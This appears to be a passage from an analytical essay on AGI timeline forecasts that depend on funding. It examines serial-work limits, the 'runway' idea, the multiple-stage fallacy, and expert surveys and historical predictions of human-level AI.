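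The economist Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, recognised part of the problem in 2013. The essay quotes him as saying that a decision "can indicate hidden info held by decision makers". But he rejects the essay's conclusion, arguing in his replies that traders will converge on whichever conditional estimate wins bets and that decision makers should use the same one. Whoever is right about markets, a donor reading a proposal is in a simpler position, because they already know everything that will go into the decision and learn nothing more about the design by funding it. They therefore need an estimate that doesn't treat the funding as evidence about the design.

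Goertzel's 2010 budget is an estimate of this kind, since he had already chosen a design and asked only for the funding to build it. The survey respondent's $2 billion to $4 billion would instead pay for a contest among many teams. A funder cannot apply the confidence that such a contest would provide to a single approach that never competed.

### How much time money can save

Even a workable approach does not speed up in proportion to its budget. Some of the research is serial work, meaning steps that must follow one another and so cannot be shortened by adding people or money. A team can't test a learning method before someone has devised it, however many testers it employs. If T₀ is the time the work would take at the present pace, s the serial share of it and k the multiple of present resources, the time with funding is

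T = T₀ × (s + (1 − s)/k).

Computer engineers use the same formula, under the name of Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program will run on more processors. For an approach that would take 40 years at its present pace, it gives these times in years:

| Serial share of the work | 2 times the resources | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 22.5 | 8.5 | 5.4 | 5 |
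| 25% | 25 | 13 | 10.3 | 10 |
| 37.5% | 27.5 | 17.5 | 15.3 | 15 |
| 50% | 30 | 22 | 20.2 | 20 |

If a quarter of the work is serial, ten times the resources would cut 40 years to 13, and no amount of money could cut it below 10. If half is serial, ten times the resources would cut it to 22. Most of the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase, and going from ten times the resources to a hundred saves only two or three more years in any row of the table.

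With unlimited resources, the formula reduces to T = T₀ × s. An approach that would take 40 years at the present pace would therefore take 5 to 15 years only if its serial share were between 12.5% and 37.5%. The required share is 5% to 15% for a 100-year approach and 25% to 75% for a 20-year one. Brain emulation and a hand-coded knowledge base presumably differ in both T₀ and s, so they would both take 5 to 15 years only if those differences happened to cancel out, which there is no technical reason to expect.

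None of the researchers who tied their dates to funding said how much of the work was serial, but one gave figures that imply it. The programmer who followed OpenCog thought AGI was one to two decades away at the current pace and five years away if money were no concern, which would make between a quarter and a half of the work serial.

A serial share in that range also weakens Goertzel's defence that his five years never began. His 2010 plan called for eleven times as many people as he had in 2007, which would stretch five years to 55 if the work divided perfectly. But if a quarter of the five-year plan's work, measured at the small team's pace, had to happen in sequence anyway, the small team would need only about 16 years:

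5 / (0.25 + 0.75/11) ≈ 15.7.

On that assumption, most of the work towards the toddler should have been finished by 2020. Goertzel could reply that his staffing varied, that clients' projects took up much of the time, or that very little of the work had to be done in sequence. The last reply fits poorly with his 2010 description of the remaining problems as the size of doctoral theses, which sound like research in which one result depends on another.

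The formula overstates how much funding would speed up the work that can be divided, because it assumes that ten times the people do ten times as much, with no time lost to hiring, meetings or incompatible code. It can also overstate how long the serial part would take, because money may shorten the steps themselves. A faster computer gives experimental results sooner. A funder can also pay several teams to attempt the same step and use whichever solution comes first. If their attempts were independent, and each team was equally likely to succeed at any moment, ten teams would cut the expected wait to a tenth. But teams with the same training who read the same papers tend to fail together, which makes the saving much smaller.

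The AI system's own training can also contain serial work. In an exchange below *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, a 2023 paper by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, a critic argued that developers could run tens of thousands of copies of a system in parallel, and that running 10,000 copies should cut the sequential learning time at least tenfold. In the formula, a tenfold speedup from 10,000 times the resources corresponds to a serial share of about 10%.

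The authors' reply was that learning from the real world would remain a bottleneck. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, could learn very quickly because a computer can simulate the game and work out who has won. Simulations of traffic are imperfect, so companies developing self-driving cars have to put them on the road and have people supervise them and label what happens. According to the reply, self-driving systems were learning more slowly than human teenagers despite massive investment. How much this matters depends on the approach. A system that learns mostly from text or from proofs that a computer can check avoids the problem, while Goertzel's plan to have large numbers of people teach Novamente would have faced it.

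Computing power seems to be the easiest thing to buy, but it also takes time to deliver. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that larger computing projects take longer to go from decision to finished product. Investors facing uncertain returns also prefer to build in stages and see the results of each before committing more. Full funding would remove their hesitation, but not the construction time. Even a national project might gain less than the comparison with the atomic bomb suggests. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that it could bring forward the growth of computing by two years. Their estimate is for computing rather than AGI, and for an industry that was already spending heavily, so a neglected approach starting from almost nothing could gain more.

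### Surface area and the runway

The formula treats the serial share as fixed, but a discovery can change it. Once someone has worked out what the remaining problems are, different teams can take one each. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) describes this using a problem's "surface area", which is how readily researchers can divide it and work on the parts in parallel. A problem with a small surface area may need a sequence of theoretical breakthroughs from a few exceptional people, whereas a rich funder can greatly speed up work on one with a large surface area, because it consists of well-defined sub-problems.

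In their example, the American government could have spent 40% of national income on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935. Nobody yet knew, as physicists did by 1942, that the project would consist of separating isotopes, working the metals and designing explosive lenses, so nobody could have said whom to hire.

Levin and Maas call the corresponding stage of AGI research the runway. By then researchers have made the main theoretical breakthroughs, and the remaining questions are clear enough for a massively funded engineering project to build AGI within several years. They envisage a project with very roughly ten to a hundred times the resources of existing ones. It might shorten a path of more than a decade to between three and a half and eight years, the lengths of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

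They distinguish three possibilities:

- A runway lies ahead, but the field needs more basic research to reach it. Large parts of human-level thought may still lack a theory.
- The field is already on the runway, although few people realise it. This would be so if developers could reach AGI by enlarging existing neural networks, a question that turns on evidence about those networks in particular.
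- There is no runway. A single unexpected insight makes AGI possible with technology that already exists, so there is never a stage at which a huge project would help much.

Levin and Maas thought the first possibility the most likely in 2020. They inferred this mainly from the behaviour of well-placed people. Almost no leading laboratory or researcher claimed to have a full engineering plan for AGI. No AI laboratory had secured even a few billion dollars a year, although five technology companies each had research budgets of more than $10 billion and could have paid for a convincing plan. There were also no credible rumours of a secret government project. Levin and Maas considered it simpler to suppose that there was no opportunity than that everyone was overlooking one.

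Levin and Maas gave less weight to the third possibility because the closest precedents, such as the Manhattan Project, the Human Genome Project and the Large Hadron Collider, all succeeded through large-scale engineering. This argument is weak. These cases come to mind as precedents because they were large engineering projects, and a list of scientific advances that came from one person's insight would support the opposite conclusion. Levin and Maas accept that nobody could show in advance that there is no runway.

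A researcher who says that AGI would take 5 to 15 years with full funding is in effect claiming that the favoured approach is already on the runway, or very near it. Goertzel made such a claim in 2020, the same year in which Levin and Maas judged that the field as a whole was not yet on the runway. They could both be right if Goertzel had found a route that others had missed, as he more or less claimed. His estimate depended on this, and investors' long lack of interest counted against it.

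Since 2020, AI companies have raised far larger sums, and in November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation, as Berg and Ho note. By the standard that Levin and Maas proposed, this behaviour suggests that the surface area has grown, at least for the approach that receives most of the money. We can infer little from it about cognitive architectures or brain emulation, which have their own missing pieces. Investors and commissions can also be wrong or copy one another.

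Levin and Maas suggest more direct signs of a runway, which a funder could ask researchers about. The funder could ask whether they can list sub-problems whose solutions would together amount to AGI, and whether there is a measured relationship between resources and results. Another question is how much of the money would go to equipment, which a funder can buy in any quantity, and how much to people who must have new ideas. It also helps if there is more than one way around each obstacle and if experiments give quick answers. Levin and Maas admit that these criteria are vague, because if the field had precise ones, it would already know how close it was.

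Goertzel's 2010 plan meets the first part of this test fairly well. He had identified the remaining unsolved problems, but he could not show that solving them would produce a general intelligence rather than just a finished version of CogPrime. He also had no measured relationship between effort and ability, so a donor could not have told from early results whether the system would have a toddler's abilities by the fifth year.

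### Whether money buys ideas

The case against short timelines under full funding rests on the claim that spending increases some research inputs much more than others. A funder can double the number of chips by paying twice as much, or a little more. Levin and Maas observe that doubling the number of researchers with doctorates doesn't reliably double the number of theoretical advances. The people most likely to have the missing ideas may already be working on the problem. Newcomers often refine existing methods, and a new idea may be unthinkable until someone has had the one before it. If AGI needs several such ideas in sequence, fully funded engineers will finish their work early and then have to wait for the remaining ideas.

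Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence holds a version of this view. Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, reports him as saying that about 2020 to 2025 was an "age of scaling", when more data and computing almost guaranteed progress. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest. He thinks fundamental new ideas are now necessary. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he predicted that making AI models another 100 times larger would make a difference but would not transform what they can do. Sutskever has an interest in saying so, because his company pitches research to investors and has much less money than the largest laboratories. Still, his estimate of 5 to 20 years is wide for someone with billions to spend, so he evidently doesn't think money has removed the uncertainty.

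One reply is that enough computing could make up for the missing ideas. *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* asks what people could build with the algorithms and ideas of 2020 if they had a trillion times more computing power, which is twelve orders of magnitude (OOMs), or factors of ten. Someone who thinks transformative AI would then be likely must believe that new ideas mainly reduce the amount of computing required, while someone who thinks it unlikely must believe that an essential idea was missing. The thought experiment is useful for locating the disagreement, but it doesn't show that funding could buy AGI. A budget a thousand times larger would supply three of the twelve factors of ten. The other nine would have to come from cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms, and finding more efficient algorithms requires ideas.

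A more modest reply seems stronger. Ideas may respond to money weakly without being indifferent to it. Researchers often get ideas from experiments, and a richer laboratory can run more of them. It can also support people whose proposals look odd, or pay someone to spend three years on a problem that would not survive a grant review. Suppose, for illustration, that half of a 40-year approach consists of finding ideas and half of engineering. If money cannot speed up the ideas at all, ten times the resources give 22 years, as before. If the rate of new ideas rises with the square root of the resources, the time becomes

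20/√10 + 20/10 ≈ 8 years.

If the number of ideas grows with the square root of funding, ten times the money yields only about three times the ideas, but the estimate still falls from outside the 5-to-15-year range to well inside it. A researcher and a critic can therefore agree that money buys ideas inefficiently and still give estimates 14 years apart. Neither has measured this relationship for a design that nobody has completed. The square root is only a convenient guess, and past a certain budget there may be no good researchers left to hire.

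### Multiplying all the steps

Conditional estimates leave out steps, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to include every one. In a paper for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, they estimated the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043. They defined this as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at or below the cost of a human, which they set at $25 an hour. A system that matched people at everything but cost $1,000 an hour to run would not count.

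They gave each step a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones had succeeded:

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI systems to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Manufacturers produce cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
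| Regulation does not derail the work | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% |
| Wars do not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |

Multiplying Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's probabilities gives 0.4%, even though they thought it more likely than not that the algorithms would exist within 20 years. Most of their pessimism concerns what happens after that, which researchers usually aren't considering when they talk about building a first AGI. If full funding made the robots and the growth in chips and electricity certain, the product would rise only to about 1.4%.

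The main objection to this method is called the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* explains it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put his chance at 75%. A candidate who has passed four such stages is probably much stronger than the forecaster believed, but forecasters find it hard to revise their opinions that far when they are only imagining the candidate's success.

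Arbital also notes that people overlook alternative routes. Trump, for example, collected enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that Silver had listed as the sixth. People are also reluctant to give probabilities close to 100%, so a longer list of steps produces a lower overall probability whatever the subject. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives an example in which a claim's correct probability is 90%. A sceptic divides the claim into two dozen parts, and a listener gives each part a generous-sounding 95%. The product is 29%. To reach 90%, the listener would have to give each part about 99.6%, which sounds reckless.

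Some of this applies to the 2043 paper. A critic objected that its steps were "unnecessarily conjunctive", because great success at one could compensate for failure at another. For example, an algorithm far more efficient than the brain would reduce the need for new chips and power stations. The authors replied that their probabilities were conditional and already accounted for this. They expected chip production to accelerate in a world where AGI was close, and would have given lower figures otherwise. They had also kept the steps general to avoid ruling out unfamiliar routes.

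Multiplying the conditional probabilities is valid. A commenter on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the rule for multiplying them is false. Jeff Kaufman, whose cryonics estimates *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* had used as a bad example, answered that he had made each one conditional on the earlier steps. But a modest error shared by all the steps can change the result a lot. If each of the ten probabilities in the 2043 paper moved halfway to certainty, so that 60% became 80% and 16% became 58%, the total would rise from 0.4% to 12%. A forecaster who was somewhat too pessimistic about AI in general would make this kind of error at every step. The 0.4% figure is therefore a poor guide to the odds, though the list of steps is a useful reminder of what "if funded" leaves out.

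The worked example at 18% is less exposed to the problem, since it multiplies only two probabilities and adds a branch for other routes. But adding up routes can make an estimate too high, an error named in the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy*. An optimist could list twelve approaches to AGI, give each a cautious 10% chance of success with full funding, and conclude that the chance of at least one succeeding is 1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 72%. That would be right only if the approaches failed for unrelated reasons. If several of them lack the same idea, such as how a system can keep learning without forgetting what it knew, funding all twelve would give far fewer than twelve independent chances of success.

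## Surveys that asked researchers about dates and money

In March 2009, 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in Washington estimated when machines would reach human level, and then how a gigantic research budget would change their answers. The budget changed their estimates by only a few years. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports the results of the survey, which is also called AGI-09. Ben Goertzel, who has made most of the known estimates that depend on funding, helped gather some of the best evidence against them. The survey is unusual because AGI researchers answered questions about both dates and money, but the sample was small and the question about money was flawed.

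### Who took part and what they predicted

Eleven of the participants worked or studied at universities: six doctoral students, four faculty members and a visiting scholar. Three led research at independent AI organisations, three led research at information technology organisations, and two were researchers at large corporations. The other two were a non-profit administrator and a software patent attorney. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, the survey team's magazine article, reports that all but four participants were actively doing AI research. It has the same title as the blog post whose author proposed spending $2 billion to $4 billion.

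Baum (2010), in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page*, explains that the team adapted its questionnaire from earlier studies of expert judgement, in particular one of climate scientists' views on aerosols. The participants answered on paper and not anonymously. They gave dates for four milestones:

- passing the Turing test, by conversing well enough to pass for a person;
- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, aged about nine;
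- doing scientific work of Nobel Prize quality;
- going beyond human level altogether.

For each milestone, participants gave a best guess and the dates by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of success. AI Impacts treats the best guesses as dates with a 50% chance, which seems to fit every participant's answers except one. The median dates for the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%, or 11, 31 and 66 years after the survey. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives the 50% dates as 2030 for the third-grade milestone, 21 years after the survey, and 2045 for the Nobel milestone.

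Individual answers varied widely. The blog post with the $2 billion to $4 billion figure cited the published chart, in which 42% of participants expected a machine to pass the Turing test within ten to twenty years without new funding. Another blogger, in a post also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, counted 15 of the 21 participants as expecting this by the 2040s, but also nine who thought AI would never exceed human level.

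A date for passing the Turing test is not quite the same as a date for AGI. Some participants asked which version of the test to assume, and the survey team encouraged them to think of an hour's conversation, since a chatbot might fool a judge for five minutes. Participants also disagreed about which milestone was hardest. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine capable of it would have to hide its superior abilities to pass for a person. Another thought an AI system might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing without being as intelligent as a child.

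### What massive funding would change

Baum and colleagues also asked how massive funding for AGI research would affect the dates. It isn't certain how much money the participants had in mind. The magazine article gives $100 billion a year, whereas AI Impacts gives $100 billion and says it was sometimes mistyped as $1 billion. Over a decade, $100 billion a year comes to $1 trillion, a thousand times the mistyped figure.

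The confusion matters less than it might, because every version was enormous by the field's standards at the time. Even $1 billion was 40 times Goertzel's five-year budget for a toddler-level AI. The blogger who wanted $2 billion to $4 billion found $100 billion "a little rich", but took the question to be how fast AGI would come if money were virtually no obstacle. That is close to what AGI researchers mean by full funding, except that the money would go to the whole field.

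If "a few years" means three to five, the median date for the Turing test would still be 2035 to 2037, or 26 to 28 years away. If the money counts as unlimited, the formula for serial work implies that 84% to 90% of the work is serial. Massive funding would bring the time down to 5 to 15 years only if the serial share were 16% to 48%.

Many participants thought that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated and capable researchers, and that massive funding would not produce these. One said that AGI required "more theoretical study than real investment". Another pointed out that developers build new tools with older ones, which takes time even in a crash programme. If these arguments about serial work are right, they apply to a researcher's favoured approach as much as to anyone else's.

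Other participants worried about what the money would do to the field. Many feared that funders would choose the wrong targets. Several thought massive funding would slow progress because scholars would concentrate on administration and making money. One expected it to encourage corruption and the suppression of dissenting views. Several mentioned well-funded efforts that had pursued a single paradigm and failed, including Japan's Fifth Generation project. They wanted modest grants spread across a variety of groups.

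The survey asked about money for AGI research in general, most of which might go to rival approaches. A researcher could therefore share all the worries about misdirected money and still say that AGI would take ten years if his or her own approach were fully funded. The blogger took part in the survey and then predicted that a well-designed project would almost certainly succeed within a decade, evidently seeing no conflict. So the small shift in the median doesn't directly refute such estimates.

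It does count against them in one way. A strong majority of the participants favoured integrative designs, like Goertzel's, over any single technique, yet their median date for the Turing test was still about 25 years away even with massive funding.

Goertzel and his co-authors argue in the magazine article that the participants' doubts about funding were very likely sincere, since the participants would have benefited most from the money. This is reasonable, but it doesn't fully fit the answers. A researcher with a small, unfashionable project might expect a $100 billion programme to pass it over, but could hope to win a modest grant. Several participants recommended giving such grants to many groups.

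Müller and Bostrom list the response rate as unknown, and AI Impacts notes that people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about AGI. That optimism would make the sample's late dates stronger evidence against the general claim. But with only 21 people, a few different volunteers could have moved the median by several years.

### Whether "ten years" is a median or a 10% date

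Müller and Bostrom surveyed a larger group of AGI researchers but asked only about dates, not money. In December 2012 they polled the 111 participants in two linked conferences in Oxford, one on AGI and one on its impacts and risks, and 72 replied. They defined HLMI as a machine able to match a typical person in most professions, an easier target than the "every task" standard that AI Impacts later used. The median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for 50% and 2065 for 90%.

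These dates were 10, 28 and 53 years ahead. As in AGI-09, "5 to 15 years" matches the 10% date and falls well before the median. This fits the suspicion that a researcher who says "ten years, if funded" is imagining a project in which very little goes wrong.

However, other groups match the range just as well. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) collects results from 20 surveys. The table below covers those that report median dates for both a 10% and a 50% chance, and gives the dates as years from the time of the survey.

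| Group | Year asked | Years to 10% date | Years to even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 participants | 2009 | 11 | 31 |
| Winter Intelligence conference | 2011 | 17 | 39 |
| Interviews by Kruel, about half with AGI researchers | 2011–12 | 13 | 23 |
| AGI conferences in Oxford | 2012 | 10 | 28 |
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2012 | 11 | 36 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 2013 | 7 | 37 |
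| Highly cited AI authors | 2013 | 11 | 37 |
| Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 2016 | 9 | 45 |
| AI experts surveyed by Walsh | 2017 | 18 | 44 |
| Conference participants surveyed by Gruetzemacher | 2018 | 28 | 56 |
| Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 2019 | 20 | 40 |
| Authors at two machine-learning conferences | 2022 | 7 | 38 |
| Authors at six leading venues | 2023 | 4 | 24 |

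The figures for the highly cited authors, 2024 and 2050, come from Müller and Bostrom's results. AI Impacts lists 2022 and 2040 for this group, which is probably a copying error because those are the medians for all the survey's respondents.

Eight of the 13 groups had a 10% date 5 to 15 years ahead. None had a 50% date in that range, and the nearest was 23 years away. But the eight include philosophers, Greek AI researchers and the field's most cited authors. Müller and Bostrom's four groups had 10% dates within four years of one another, from 2020 to 2024, although people at the philosophy conference were often critical of claims that AI would progress easily. The match with the 10% date is therefore weak evidence about AGI researchers in particular. Many people seem to have given human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within about ten years.

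AGI researchers did differ on the date for a 50% chance. Theirs was 2040, eight to ten years earlier than those of Müller and Bostrom's other groups. AI Impacts suggests that AGI researchers may be biased, because optimistic people are more likely to join the field and people generally underestimate how long their own projects will take. It also says that they probably have the most relevant expertise. The survey results can't show whether bias or expertise explains the earlier date.

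Müller and Bostrom also looked for a correlation between respondents' dates and the approaches they thought most promising, but found no relevant one. Respondents could choose several of 17 options, which ranged from neural networks to "no method". In the AGI group, 46% chose whole brain emulation, while none of the highly cited authors did. Across all groups, 42% chose integrated cognitive architectures and about a third chose methods that were still completely unknown.

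This matters for explaining why advocates of such different plans give similar estimates. If people worked out their dates from the work each approach required, those who chose brain emulation should have given different dates from those who chose cognitive architectures. The survey had 170 respondents, who each chose several options, so it could have missed a modest difference but should have shown a large one.

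Participants in the AGI-09 survey gave a date for a 10% chance of AI passing the Turing test that was 20 years earlier than their date for a 50% chance. They expected massive funding to close only a few years of that gap, so they did not see lack of money as the main reason AI might pass the test at the later date rather than the earlier one.

In 2018 Marek Rosa of GoodAI said that if he had to name one date for human-level AI, he would say ten years, because it was vague and "anything can happen in ten years", according to the World Economic Forum. Ryota Kanai, who runs the company Araya, answered the same question with 2030, Tomas Mikolov guessed 50 years, and Kenneth Stanley of Uber AI Labs gave a range of 20 to 2,000 years. Goertzel chose 8 December 2026, his 60th birthday, and joked that he would delay AGI until then to have a great party.

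### How much past progress depended on money

In 2016 Katja Grace, John Salvatier and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers how much less progress AI would have made with fewer resources. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the wording and the results. Each respondent received three questions chosen at random from a set of five about the previous decade, and 59 to 71 people answered each question.

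| Imagined change over the decade | Median loss of progress |
|---|---|
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% |
| Half as much funding | 40% |
| Half as much effort on training data | 40% |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% |
| Computing costs fall by a factor of 5 instead of 20 | 50% |

The median respondent thought money mattered a good deal, but that progress was less than proportional to it. The formula for serial work can turn this into a rough estimate. With half the resources, the work takes s + 2(1 − s) = 2 − s times as long, so progress in a decade falls to 1/(2 − s) of its former amount. A 40% loss means that

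1/(2 − s) = 0.6, so s = 1/3.

With a serial share of one-third, an approach that would take 40 years at its present pace would take 16 years with ten times the funding and about 13 with unlimited funding. Both figures are close to the top of the 5-to-15-year range. The answer about researcher effort, a 30% loss, implies a serial share of about 57%. The same approach would then take at least 23 years, however many researchers joined it.

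The same answer is close to the square-root relationship used earlier as a guess about how the output of ideas depends on resources. If progress rose with the square root of researcher effort, halving the effort would reduce progress by 29%. The respondents were giving quick impressions, so their answer doesn't prove the relationship, but it shows that the guess was close to ordinary opinion among machine-learning researchers.

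These respondents expected money to help much more than the AGI-09 participants did. Their median answer about funding implies that doubling it would shorten a 31-year wait to about 21 years, a larger reduction than the AGI-09 group expected from $100 billion. This may be partly because the 2016 respondents were judging past progress in a field with working methods, where laboratories knew what to do with their next grant, while the AGI-09 participants were predicting progress toward a machine for which many of them thought the theory was missing.

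The estimate of 16 years is probably too optimistic, because it extrapolates from an answer about halving funding to a tenfold increase. Halving a laboratory's budget stops work that its staff had already judged worth doing, while multiplying it by ten requires them to find much more such work. The estimate also depends on the assumption that past progress in AI was steady movement towards AGI, which the researchers were not asked to make.

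In the algorithm question, half as much algorithmic progress meant that conceptual insights arrived half as often. The median respondent thought this would have reduced AI progress by 50%, compared with 30% for halving researcher effort. If halving effort also halved the number of insights, it should have reduced progress by at least as much as halving insights alone. Respondents apparently expected half the effort to produce more than half the insights, which fits Levin and Maas's view of theoretical advances. But different mixes of people answered the two questions, so the comparison is rough.

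### Whether current methods would be enough

People who think that today's methods lack something essential should expect less from spending more on them. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society in the United States, surveyed researchers for its 2025 panel report on the future of AI research. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

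Opinion was more divided in a smaller poll in October 2026, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI and machine learning. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% thought AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those in its training.

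According to Playtech, 22.3% of the same respondents believed AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, for a total of 66%. Since 52.4% thought a breakthrough was necessary, at least 18% must have held that view while also believing that AGI existed or would arrive within five years. Some may have meant different things by AGI in the two answers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* takes the belief that AGI already exists as a sign of continuing disagreement about its definition.

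The two surveys can't show that opinion changed between 2025 and 2026, because the questions and respondents were different. A media poll of 103 researchers is also weak evidence about the whole field. Neither survey measured how confident researchers are in the approaches they favour. Goertzel, for instance, could agree with the AAAI majority about scaling and still expect his own architecture to succeed within a few years.

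### Recent forecasts without extra funding

Portfolio reports that the AI Impacts surveys put the even-odds date for HLMI at 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. That last date is now 16 years away, but the answers behind it are from December 2024, and the respondents might give a different date if asked again.

AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses for that round and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. After removing people it had invited by mistake, it analysed answers from 1,580. A large sample reduces the influence of any one person, but it doesn't correct for any differences between people who replied and people who didn't.

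The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 panel appears less optimistic. Its median expert gave 2050 for AGI and its median superforecaster gave 2047. The institute set a demanding standard, requiring AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. It is therefore unclear how much of the eight-year difference from the AI Impacts date reflects disagreement about progress rather than the different standards.

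The panel's median year also depends on a condition, namely that AGI arrives before 2100. The experts' median probability for that was 80%, strictly for the prospect that most panellists would agree by then that AGI existed. Someone who held both median views would give AGI by 2050 a probability of

0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%.

Their unconditional 50% date would be later than 2050. It would come when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. This is only an illustration, since the median probability and the median year may come from different experts.

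The panel's estimate assumes that AGI will arrive this century, so it excludes every future in which AGI fails to arrive by then, whether for lack of money, ideas or anything else. A funder who read "2050" as the date to expect from present spending would therefore be too optimistic. The panel was also not asked for the date with full funding, a condition that would help to cause AGI but leave open whether it arrives.

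The panel's experts also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Sarma and colleagues' RAND review cites results from an earlier round, in which a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2040 at 81%, while another quarter put it at 30%. Experts are unlikely to disagree less about AGI, since solving a Millennium Prize problem is a well-defined achievement.

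Like the surveys, other forecasting methods now give earlier dates. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a website where members make and score forecasts, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Metaculus has to specify criteria that someone can check, which tends to make its target easier to reach than AGI in the usual sense. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used a model based on computing power to estimate a median date of around 2050. Later analyses that applied newer trends to such models gave central estimates around 2030.

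Sarma and colleagues think the case for earlier dates is stronger because the different methods' estimates moved in the same direction, though they stress that all the methods have serious limitations. Forecasters also read one another's work and react to the same new AI systems, so the agreement between methods is not independent confirmation. The RAND review is more a guide to this literature than a systematic assessment. Large language models drafted most of its text under the direction of human researchers, who checked and revised it.

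Even forecasters who state no funding condition now tend to assume a great deal of money. Sarma and colleagues say they largely assume that present trends in investment and scaling will persist, and that a long stagnation would call for a different kind of analysis. A $100 billion programme was a thought experiment in 2009, but by 2026 four technology companies were planning to spend several times as much in a single year, much of it on data centres for AI. Some of the difference between the 2009 forecasts and today's may therefore reflect funding that has arrived, although mostly for neural networks and not for the designs that the AGI-09 participants preferred.

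Baum and colleagues' survey was an early attempt to collect the conditional estimates that Sarma and colleagues want. A better survey would specify one sum of money and ask each researcher for two AGI dates, one if the money went to the whole field and one if it all went to the researcher's own approach. It would also ask for the probability that the approach works at all.

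## Collections of past predictions

Several people have collected public predictions of human-level AI to see whether they tend to put it the same number of years away, regardless of when they were made. If a researcher in 1965 and another in 2005 both thought human-level AI was 20 years away, their estimates may reflect habit more than knowledge. Published predictions do cluster, but at about 15 to 25 years rather than 5 to 15, and the evidence for the cluster is weaker than it first looked.

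### How 95 statements became dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, examined 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered them from the literature for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Only 95 gave a time for human-level AI. Many of the others gave no date, and some were philosophical arguments that machines could never think. The sample is small compared with the roughly 1,300 public predictions by 2018 that AI Impacts counted, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

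Very few of the 95 stated a year with even odds, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each one to a single date by hand:

- For a range, he took the midpoint, rounded down.
- For a year with a 50% chance, he took that year.
- For a group of experts, he took the median expert's date.
- For a date that referred to partial or superintelligent AI, he used it uncorrected if the predictor gave no other.

Phrases such as "within thirty years" required a judgement about whether thirty years was the estimate itself or the end of a range with a midpoint of fifteen.

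These rules discard a lot of information. Goertzel's "3 to 10 years" from about 2008 would become 2014, with no mention of adequate funding. His 2010 estimate of five years to an AGI toddler would become 2015, with no mention of the $25 million in funding or the toddler.

Armstrong and Sotala found that 34 of the 95 predictions, or 36%, put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, which they summarise as 15 to 25 years. If people had spread their predictions evenly over the next 75 years, a ten-year band would have contained only 13% of them. Experts' predictions often differed by fifty years, and seven predictions were for dates after 2100.

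One explanation is that 20 years is a convenient answer because it is soon enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant, but too far off for anyone to prove the predictor wrong during their career. This doesn't explain predictions of 5 to 15 years, because someone who says "ten years" will probably still be working when the date arrives. However, a prediction that applies only "if funded" can't be proved wrong while the work remains unfunded.

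If predictions kept placing AGI the same number of years away, that wouldn't prove the predictors were careless. Suppose AGI depends on an insight that has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year. It then has about a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years, since 0.966²⁰ ≈ 0.5. If it hasn't arrived a decade from now, the chance of it arriving within the following 20 years will still be about 50%. This reasoning doesn't apply to estimates based on a schedule of work. If a team needs five years of programming and has done two of them, it should have three left.

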